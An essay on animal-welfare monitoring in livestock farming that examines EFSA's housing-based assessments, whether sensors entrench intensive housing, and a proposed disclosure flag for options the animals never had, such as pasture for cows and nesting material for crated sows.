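The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Commission scientific advice, can identify problems with a pen before the animals in it show harm. In its recent opinions on farm animals, EFSA assesses the welfare consequences of housing systems. These include injury and disease, but also restricted movement and the inability to perform particular behaviours, such as exploring or foraging. EFSA then identifies the housing features that cause each consequence, the animal-based measures that could help detect it, and ways to prevent it.

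A growing pig kept on bare slats may trigger no sensor alerts because its ear tag records normal activity, a microphone picks up no coughing, and it gains weight as expected. EFSA's method still counts the pig's inability to explore and forage as a welfare consequence of the pen, based on the bare floor and what researchers know about pigs in general.

EFSA treats an animal's inability to perform a behaviour as harmful because it frustrates the animal's motivation to perform it. The method therefore depends on evidence of that motivation from animals that had the option, such as the cows that pushed a weighted gate to reach pasture. Without such an experiment, the experts must rely on judgement and could make the same kind of untested assumption as the researchers who labelled calls made in a bare arena as negative.

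EFSA recommends 20 square metres per calf. No calf in the Dutch play study had that much space, so a benchmark built from those farms could not have produced that figure.

Some of EFSA's older findings concern harms that sensors can detect. Stevenson quotes its 2009 conclusion that cows kept off pasture all year have a higher risk of lameness, hoof problems, mastitis and several other diseases. A regulator that compared many grazing and housed herds might see the higher risk in lameness data. It could not tell from one herd's lameness rate whether the cows had pasture, because a housed herd with excellent hoof care may have less lameness than a neglected herd in a field.

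EFSA's method can't distinguish those two herds by management either, because it assigns the same list of welfare consequences to any two farms with the same type of pen, even if one farmer treats sick animals promptly and the other leaves them to die. The method is well suited to deciding which housing the law should allow, but an inspector checking a particular farm also needs to know how its animals are doing.

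### Does monitoring entrench intensive housing?

Stevenson works for Compassion in World Farming, which also launched the cage petition. He accepts that early detection of disease and lameness helps animals, but he worries that it will keep intensive systems in use by making them easier to manage. Tuyttens and colleagues share the worry and add that farmers may adapt housing to suit the sensors. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports that critics are still making a similar case about software that detects pain. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

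1. Large, intensive farms are the most likely to adopt monitoring technology.
2. The technology works best in plain, uniform housing, so farmers will increasingly build housing to suit it.
3. Monitoring makes intensive farms easier and more profitable to run.
4. Intensive housing has little potential for good welfare, however well people manage it.
5. Monitoring relieves the symptoms of bad housing and so reduces the pressure to replace it.

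If all five are true, farms will keep intensive housing longer than they would without monitoring, even if the monitoring helps the animals in it.

There is good evidence that large farms are more likely to adopt sensor technology. Tuyttens and colleagues cite one study in which herd size was a leading determinant of adoption, and another in which automated dairy farms had larger herds, higher milk yields and more cows per worker. These findings don't show that the technology made the farms large. Large farms also have a financial reason to adopt it, because a camera system costs less per animal when it covers more animals. Outdoor farms may lack power or a wireless signal where the animals are.

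**Housing built for sensors.** Cameras have trouble with some surroundings, as the calf tracker did with white calves on pale straw. Tuyttens and colleagues infer that this will favour barren housing, and they call the adaptation of housing to technology seemingly inevitable. But they give no example of a farmer who removed straw to help a camera. Their best example of housing adapted to technology is probably the milking robot, which they say promotes keeping cows indoors all year. It does so because cows have to stay within reach of the machine, not because a camera needs a plain background.

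Some evidence suggests that monitoring saves labour. Among dairy farms with conventional milking systems, those with sensors used fewer hours of work per cow than those without. Tuyttens and colleagues expect that economic pressure will lead farmers to use the saved time to keep bigger herds rather than give each animal more attention. This prediction is plausible, but they acknowledge that a farmer could spend the time with the animals that need it most.

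**Low potential for good welfare.** The strength of this premise depends on what welfare includes. If it includes exploring, nesting and grazing, housing that prevents these behaviors clearly limits welfare, however good the management. If welfare means only physical health, the evidence is more mixed. Tuyttens and colleagues report that deaths and infectious disease generally increase with herd size, but they call the link between herd size and welfare complex, and large herds don't have to be kept in barren barns.

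The choice of indicators could therefore affect which housing scores well. Tuyttens and colleagues argue that a definition of welfare based on health favours restrictive systems, because people can control an animal's physical condition more closely in them. If the Commission's indicators mostly measured disease, lameness and death, a well-run cage farm could score very well.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that monitoring reduces the pressure to change housing, and that claim has the least evidence. Stevenson gives the example of a system that detects the first signs of tail biting, which a farmer might treat as a substitute for giving the pigs something to root in. This is plausible, but neither Stevenson nor Tuyttens and colleagues cite a comparison of how long farms keep their housing with and without monitoring.

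Monitoring can also lead to better housing. Some farmers who supply M&S redesigned their stalls after seeing data on how long their cows lay down. The Vienna alarms are meant to help farmers keep sows loose until just before birth. Stevenson himself says that a lameness detector for cows on pasture would support a better system. Whether monitoring entrenches bad housing probably depends on what developers build and whether the law still allows that housing.

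A 12-year transition would give researchers a good opportunity to test the argument on hens. They could record which cage farms have monitoring when the law takes effect, then track when each one converts. They would have to compare farms of similar size with cages of similar age, because a farmer who has just bought new cages has a strong reason to wait. If the monitored farms converted later, that would be the first real evidence for the step in the argument that is now mostly conjecture. The worry would look much weaker, at least for hens, if they converted at the same time or sooner.

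### What outcome measures catch

People who prefer outcome measures have a strong reply to Stevenson, which is that a bad farm can comply with equipment rules, since a shed may have every required perch and nest box and still be full of sick hens. Counting sick and injured hens identifies such a farm, whatever housing system it uses. Judging farms by these results also lets farmers find their own solutions, which matters when nobody knows in advance which design will work.

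Housing that gives animals more options does not always improve their welfare. On the German farm with badly adapted free pens, far more piglets died in the pens than in the farrowing crates. An inspector who checked only whether the sows could turn round would have preferred the pens. A hen reared without perches may not know how to reach the ones in a new aviary, so providing them may give her little extra choice.

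Breeding provides the best argument for measuring outcomes, because it causes some of the worst welfare problems whatever the housing. Stevenson quotes EFSA's 2009 conclusion that long-term selection for high milk yield is "the major factor causing poor welfare" in dairy cows, particularly through health problems. He also cites research identifying fast growth as the main risk factor for leg problems in broilers, and advice from the UK's Farm Animal Welfare Council that hens may not be able to lay around 300 eggs in a cycle and also have bones strong enough to resist fractures. Inspections of space and litter would miss these problems unless the regulator also scored lameness and fractures.

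This supports part of Stevenson's case, since he includes breeding for high yields and fast growth in his definition of an intensive system. But it also means that changing only the housing may leave much of the suffering in place, because a fast-growing broiler can be lame even when it is kept in a field.

The reply does not show that outcome measures are enough, because counting sick and injured animals can't reveal that a healthy hen has nowhere to dust-bathe. Her behaviour might, but only if assessors already know to look for dust-bathing and treat its absence as a problem.

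How a law combines the two kinds of indicator could also matter as much as which indicators it includes. If inspectors scored farms from 0 to 100 on each of the eight indicators in the table and took the average, a well-run cage farm with 0 for stocking density and 90 for everything else would average 79. It would rank above an ordinary barn with 75 for everything, because its good health scores would outweigh its failure on space.

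Adding more health indicators would widen the cage farm's lead. The Commission could avoid this by requiring farms to provide certain resources to pass, so that a high health score could not make up for a missing nest or too little space. It could then use outcomes to compare the farms that pass. A ban on cages is one such requirement. Inspectors could check it by walking into the shed, but they would still need to count the lame and injured hens to find out how well the farm was looking after its flock.

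## When a model should flag options the animals never had

An inspector who walks into a hen shed can see that it has no nest boxes. Someone who receives only the sensor data from that shed may have no way to find out. The seven cases differ in how much their own data could reveal:

| Case | What it measures | Where the housing enters | Could its own data reveal this? | What outside evidence would |
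|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow tags and broiler cameras | Steps, lying and eating time; flock movement | The norm for alerts | Only if the problem starts suddenly | Other farms; fixed scales such as foot scores |
| Pig call classifiers | Resemblance to calls labelled positive or negative | The labels and the situations recorded | No | Pigs' own choices between concrete, straw and soil |
| Milking robots | Visits, milk yield and pellets | The choice set | No | Opening the gate to pasture |
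| Tracked hens | Trips through the pop hole and time outside | The hens' upbringing | Partly, if researchers keep the readings of hens that turn back | Flocks reared in different ways |
| Crated sows | Movement before birth | The choice set | Partly, if software can recognise pawing and rooting | Loose sows wearing the same sensors |
| Calf play | Share of time spent playing | The range of pens recorded | Yes, within that range | Calves with more space, and tests of whether they want it |
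| EU welfare indicators | Mostly disease, injury and death | The choice of indicators | Only if the lack causes injury or abnormal behaviour | Inspecting the housing |

### Traces and gaps

Animals sometimes behave in ways that suggest an option is missing. A crated sow paws at the floor on the day before she gives birth, and a hen that is afraid of the range may walk to the pop hole and turn back. Such behaviour can have more than one explanation, but a developer could at least write software to detect it.

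In other cases, the data contain no sign of the missing option. Robot logs from a closed barn contain no grazing, and pig calls recorded indoors include none from pigs rooting in soil. The same animal can also show signs of wanting one missing option but not another. The crated sow's pawing suggests that she wants straw, but it doesn't indicate whether she also wants to walk to a nest site.

An animal may have lost a lot even if there is no sign of it in the data. A cow shut in after a summer on grass might stand at the gate, but a cow that has never been out has no particular reason to. Software that flags a missing option only when it finds signs of frustration could therefore favour farms that never offered the option.

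Software can search the data for traces the animals left, but a person has to record which options they never had. In a closed barn, that person would record that the gate was shut.

### When nobody records the closed gate

Researchers who study how robots learn from people use the term "choice set misspecification" for a robot's mistake about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

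A developer could make the same mistake with the cow whose 1,000 moves in a closed barn left the value of pasture undetermined. Suppose the developer doesn't know that the gate was shut and lists pasture as an option throughout. If pasture has a weight of w, and the robot, feed and cubicles have a combined weight of 10, the probability that she never once chooses pasture is:

(10 / (10 + w))^1000

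If w is 0.1, a tenth of the robot's weight, this comes to about 1 in 21,000. The model would therefore infer an even lower weight for pasture. It would treat a gap in the data as strong evidence that she doesn't want to go out, and more data from the same barn would only strengthen that inference.

Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind on simulated people and robots in small grid worlds. Most did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes a similar mistake about skill. If a robot overestimates how well someone can hold a cup upright, it may conclude that the person meant to spill it. A model could likewise conclude that a hen prefers to stay off a perch when she never learned to reach it.

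These are toy problems about people, and it is unclear how often farm software makes this mistake. The precaution takes little work, though. Yang and colleagues already file their calf videos by farm, pen, camera and date, so one table describing each pen would be enough to link every clip to the pen's space, floor and bedding.

### What researchers have proposed

Tuyttens and colleagues come closest to proposing a flag. Besides the disclaimer and the end to claims about overall welfare, they want developers to report the conditions in which a system has and has not been validated, and they want an experienced person to assess the animals too. Tuyttens and colleagues expect the disclaimer to deal mainly with feelings, which sensors measure badly. A missing option is a different problem, because even a perfect sensor for feelings couldn't show how a cow would feel in a field she has never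 entered.

In *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, a brief for the Scottish research consortium SEFARI, Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025) want quality checks like those for people's wearable health devices. They cite a review in which only 5% of the pig sensor systems on sale had external validation, and they call for testing in different management systems. Such testing would show whether a sensor works in both a straw pen and a crate, but they don't ask developers to state what the animals in either one lacked.

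In *The shape of welfare*, the philosopher Ian Werkheiser starts from the fact that people disagree about what welfare is. Going outside lets a chicken hunt for insects but also exposes her to disease and predators, and a single score can't show both. He proposes a radar chart, with an axis for each kind of welfare and the scores joined into a shape. Conflicting goals would sit on opposite sides of the chart, and shoppers could look for the shape that matches their values.

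The radar chart can leave out options the animals never had, because an option nobody thought of has no axis. For a cow kept indoors all year, the axis for outdoor access should show zero, while an axis for how much she wants to go out should be marked "no data". A smaller problem is that Werkheiser hopes the shapes will grow over time, but their size depends partly on the order of the axes. With four axes, scores of 10, 10, 2 and 2 in that order give an area of 72, while alternating the same scores gives 40.

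Elliott and Werkheiser (2023), in *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming*, discuss what developers should disclose to five audiences: scientists and engineers, farmers, consumers, industry groups and regulators. The information they list includes a system's limitations, the conditions in which developers tested it, and the values built into it. They warn that developers may be unable to identify blind spots caused by biased training data, because nobody fully understands how the algorithms work. Absent options are easier to identify, because developers can see that a barn had no straw without understanding the algorithm.

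### Documents that already have room for it

Machine-learning researchers have designed standard documents that could record this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a list of questions for anyone who publishes a data set. One question is whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set and, if not, why not. A developer with recordings from crated sows could answer this in a sentence.

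But the datasheet lets creators skip several questions if their data don't relate to people. These include the question about subpopulations, where creators would naturally list breeds and types of housing, and the questions about consent and the effects on those recorded. Pigs can't consent, but a developer could still describe which pigs the data cover and how the product might affect them.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes a similar document for finished models, with a field for out-of-scope uses. The maker of a lying-time tag could write "not for use as evidence that cows prefer their bedding" there. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the field in its template. Automation could be a drawback here, since a generated card can't include the fact that a barn had no straw unless somebody has written it down. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets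 because they want creators to think about the questions before collecting any data.

A developer's choice of data can also limit which housing a model covers. *Tracking Ethological Behaviors of Broiler Chickens Through Computer Vision* (2026) used only public videos that showed relevant natural behaviours and came from climate-controlled facilities. The paper discloses this, but a farmer using the resulting phone app would probably never see that disclosure.

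Webster and Rutz (2020), in *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, give biologists a checklist for declaring how unusual their animals are in seven respects, including rearing history, genetic make-up and earlier experience. The checklist would work well for hens reared without perches, but none of the seven covers the options open to the animals during the study, so a developer would have to add that.

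None of these publications proposes that a statement about options the animals never had should accompany a model's output. The triggers, sample text and choice of recipients below are a synthesis of the published proposals and the seven cases. Nobody has tested them on a farm.

### Why existing safeguards stay silent

Many models can already decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe such a model as a predictor h combined with a rejector, a second component that judges whether the prediction is safe to use. For an input x, the model's output m(x) is:

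m(x) = no answer, if the rejector rejects x; otherwise h(x)

The survey describes two reasons for a model to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't reliably find the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) still divides the field the same way.

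A model that rejects unusual readings would not flag a crated sow if it had learned from crated sows. Suppose that a birth monitor's training data came from crated sows whose activity scores on the last day before birth averaged 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If it rejected anything more than three standard deviations from the average, it would make predictions only for scores between 8 and 32. A crated sow pawing at concrete, with nothing to build a nest from, might score 22 and get a prediction. A loose sow carrying straw across a pen to build her nest might score 36 and get none.

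Ambiguity rejection doesn't help either, because it applies only to what the model was trained to predict. The monitor may predict with high confidence that a sow will give birth tonight, but it was never trained to predict whether she wants straw.

Novelty rejection, which detects when an animal is unlike those in the data, is still worth having. A developer can add it to a finished product without retraining the predictor, and it would give some warning when a farmer moves the equipment from crates to pens. But it doesn't replace the flag, which has to cover options that none of the animals in the data had.

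### Four possible triggers

**The option is absent from the data.** A flag needs this condition, but a model that used it alone would flag a closed barn's lack of a beach as well as its lack of pasture. The condition can also miss cases. A free-range hen has a range outside the door, so the model wouldn't flag it even if she had never learned to use it. Developers could count an option as available only if the animal knows how to reach it, but someone would have to check whether she does.

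The best evidence that a missing option matters is that animals of the same kind, with experience of it, have worked to get it. Pasture meets this test, because cows pushed nearly as much weight to reach it as to reach fresh feed. Time spent is a weaker guide than effort or choice, and a developer who looked only at hours would have left pasture off the list of options to flag. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Charlton and colleagues, who led cows one at a time to a point 48 metres from both the barn and the pasture. The cows chose the pasture 66.2% of the time, yet over the whole day they spent more time indoors.

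This trigger works only if somebody has run the experiment. The Dutch play study didn't test whether calves would work for more space, so it can't be used to add 20 square metres to the list. An animal may also want something even if a test fails to show it. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites the example of mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with one drink at each end, they visited both ends equally and rarely drank anything. An option without good evidence should therefore count as unknown.

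A model could flag a missing option when animals perform a redirected behaviour. Crated sows meet this criterion because they root and paw at a bare floor. Cows that have never been outside probably wouldn't meet it, even though other cows work to reach pasture. If developers include stereotypies, the model can also keep flagging for too long, because some sows went on performing them after farmers opened the crate. The criterion is more useful for deciding what to test next than for deciding what animals want.

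**The model is running in housing it was not trained in.** The Bavarian collar model, whose error rate nearly tripled between pasture and barn, meets this condition, but a crate monitor used in a crate does not. A model can also be inaccurate in familiar housing. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a model of cattle posture that scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a random split of the data, but 0.49 on a separate group of cattle recorded a year later. The farmer in such a case needs a warning that the readings may be wrong, which is different from being told that the cows have never had a field.

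A workable rule would first identify the options absent from the data. It would list an option as known to be wanted if experienced animals have worked for it, or if a scientific body such as EFSA describes the animals as highly motivated to get it. It would list an option as unknown until tested if the only evidence for it is redirected behaviour or such a body's recommendation on housing. New housing would trigger a separate warning about accuracy.

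| Animal and option | Absent from the data? | Evidence that animals want it | Redirected behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a closed barn, pasture | Yes | Cows pushed a weighted gate | None established | Known to be wanted |
| Crated sow, nesting material | Yes | EFSA describes sows as highly motivated | Yes | Known to be wanted |
| Calf in a Dutch pen, 20 m² | Yes | Not tested in the study | None established | Unknown |
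| Free-range hen that stays in, range | No | Most hens in Dawkins's tests chose an outside run | None established | No flag, but a note on rearing |

The table's entry for the sow is based on EFSA's summary of the evidence, so it is less certain than the entry for the cow, which is based on a measured weight that other researchers can check.

### A flag for a crated-sow monitor

Here is how the full text might read for an ear tag that predicts birth, written as if by its manufacturer:

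> **Birth alerts for sows in farrowing crates: what the system does not cover**
>
> This system predicts when a sow will give birth. We developed and tested it on sows in crates without nesting material. A normal reading or a correct alert is not evidence that a sow is comfortable or has what she wants. The tag records how much a sow moves, not what she is doing, so it can't distinguish nest-building from restlessness or pain. No sow in our data could turn round, gather straw or walk to a nest site, so our data contain none of these behaviours. Sows are known to want nesting material on the day before birth, and the European Food Safety Authority describes them as highly motivated to get it. Crated sows root and paw at the bare floor at this time, using movements that loose sows use to build a nest. We don't know how hard a sow will work for nesting material compared with food, whether she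 will work for room to turn round just before birth, or whether she would still look for a nest site if she had straw. Sows may also want things that nobody has tested. When the alert arrives, you can give the sow nesting material if your floor and drains allow it. The crate should stay unless you have another way to protect the piglets. The system's predictions may be less accurate in pens. An independent welfare scientist reviews this text every two years.

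Room to turn round was the hardest item to place. In *Gilts prefer an open pen to a stall*, young female pigs that had never been in a crate preferred the pen. The paper also cites research in which sows strongly preferred unlocked stalls to locked ones, whether they came from stalls or group housing. This is good evidence that pigs dislike confinement in general. But the stalls in these studies were not farrowing crates, and a sow about to give birth may have different priorities, so "unknown" is the more careful label, though a reviewer could reasonably place the item higher.

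The "unknown" section also keeps readers from assuming that a short list of known wants is complete. If the flag listed only nesting material, a farmer who provided some could conclude that the crate now gave the sow everything she wanted.

### Who should get it, and when

The text above is about 250 words long and would be the same every day, so a farmer would learn nothing from reading it again. Dairy farmers in Kentucky checked the cow after only 21% of their alerts, even though each alert was about a particular animal. Attention is also scarce on pig farms, where one stock-worker told Baxter and colleagues, "I'm paid to watch the animals", not a camera.

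The daily message should contain only what the farmer can act on that day, such as "Sow 14 is likely to give birth tonight. Add nesting material now." The farmer should get the full text when the system is installed, and again when the housing or the evidence changes.

Certification and audit are probably the best place for the remaining flags. They record facts that stay the same for years, which suits auditors, who visit rarely, compare farms and decide what each farm may claim. Suppose a pig farm shows an auditor twelve months of records with few alerts and asks for a high welfare grade. If the flag is attached, the auditor could accept the records as evidence about health and births, but not as evidence that the sows could do what they wanted. Retailers need the same information before they print a welfare score on a packet. Scientists need the table of pens behind the flag so that they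 don't conclude an animal refused an option when a closed gate kept it out.

Elliott and Werkheiser suggest that trusted third parties verify developers' claims. Verification matters more for flags about missing options than for most disclosures, because a manufacturer has little reason to point out what its customers' barns lack when those customers may take it as criticism.

### Endless options

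Critics could object that no list of absent options would ever be complete. Researchers designing experiments have the same difficulty. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* acknowledges that its experiment limited the birds' choices, and that people instinctively see a soiled floor as undesirable. In *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling*, chicks pushed a door to reach a new bedding, but the set-up could compare only one new bedding with the home litter at a time. Comparing every pair would take 45 tests for ten options and 190 for twenty.

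The rule avoids most of this problem by listing an option only when there is some positive reason to, so nobody has to rule out options like beaches. The list will miss any option that matters to pigs but that no scientist has thought to test. Even so, a short list with a section for unknowns is more informative than no list.

### Animals that breeding has changed

Farm animals differ from their wild ancestors, and breeders may have changed what they want as well as how fast they grow. Webster and Rutz give examples of how much genetic make-up can matter. In wild-type rats, losing territorial fights early in life has different effects from those it has in a common laboratory strain. The changes can be hard to guess, too. One might expect domestic fish to be sluggish, but domestic guppies swam farther than feral ones in a study that Webster and Rutz cite. (Not everyone thinks their checklist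 goes far enough. Farrar and Ostojić, in *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, agree that biased samples are a serious problem but call for a broader and more cautious approach.)

This is a good reason not to infer a modern sow's wants from wild boar. It doesn't favour the crate, though, because we can't assume that breeding has removed a want either. Wants need to be tested in the animals that farmers actually keep, which is why the second trigger requires evidence from animals of the same kind. The cows at the weighted gate were Holsteins, an ordinary dairy breed. Evidence from laying hens shouldn't be enough to list an option as known to be wanted by a fast-growing broiler.

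### Wanting something harmful

*Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out, in discussing preference tests, that animals sometimes want what is bad for them and don't necessarily suffer without what they prefer. What animals want also changes with circumstances. In an experiment by Dawkins described in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, hens normally chose a cage with litter and no food over a wire-floored cage with food, but hens that had gone without food chose the wire-floored cage.

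Flagging an option as "known to be wanted" therefore doesn't mean it should be provided. Loose sows may want space that puts their piglets at risk, and on one German farm far more piglets died in free pens than in crates. The flag should appear next to the health data, as on Werkheiser's chart, so that whoever decides can see both.

How much a want should count when it conflicts with health depends on one's view of welfare. Dawkins argued in 1985 that animals suffer if they lack something they would work hard for. On that view, pushing through a weighted gate matters more morally than simply choosing between two cages. Werkheiser (2020), in *Technology and responsibility*, suggests adding autonomy, an animal's ability to make choices and get what it prefers, to the usual accounts of welfare. He accepts that this will sometimes conflict with health. On his view, a closed gate is a loss even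 to a cow who would get wet feet if she went out. Someone who counts only health would not see the closed gate as a loss to that cow, but could still use the flag to check what a welfare score leaves out.

### A flag in place of straw

Most worryingly, companies might adopt the flag because it is cheaper than changing the housing. A manufacturer could print the specimen text and a retailer could file it while the sow still paws at concrete. Elliott and Werkheiser report a similar concern that the industry could use the technology in general as "cover" for intensive farming.

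Werkheiser considers a related objection, that his chart would help excuse exploiting animals at all. Following the philosopher Paul Thompson, he replies that whether people should eat animal products is logically separate from how to improve the farms that exist. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the narrower worry about whether those farms will improve. He also suggests that if the shapes on the chart never grew, campaigners would have a better case for changing the law. The flag could help them in the same way, since a manufacturer would be on record as saying that sows want something the crate doesn't provide.

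A certifier could make the flag harder to ignore by attaching a consequence to it. For example, it could withhold the top grade from a farm while anything remained under "known to be wanted", unless the farm showed that providing the missing item would do more harm than good. The certifier could also test whether the flag works by including the text in the audit reports of half its pig farms, chosen at random, and counting how many farms in each half were providing nesting material two years later. If the flagged farms were no more likely to provide it than the others, the certifier should stop relying on disclosure and require the material.
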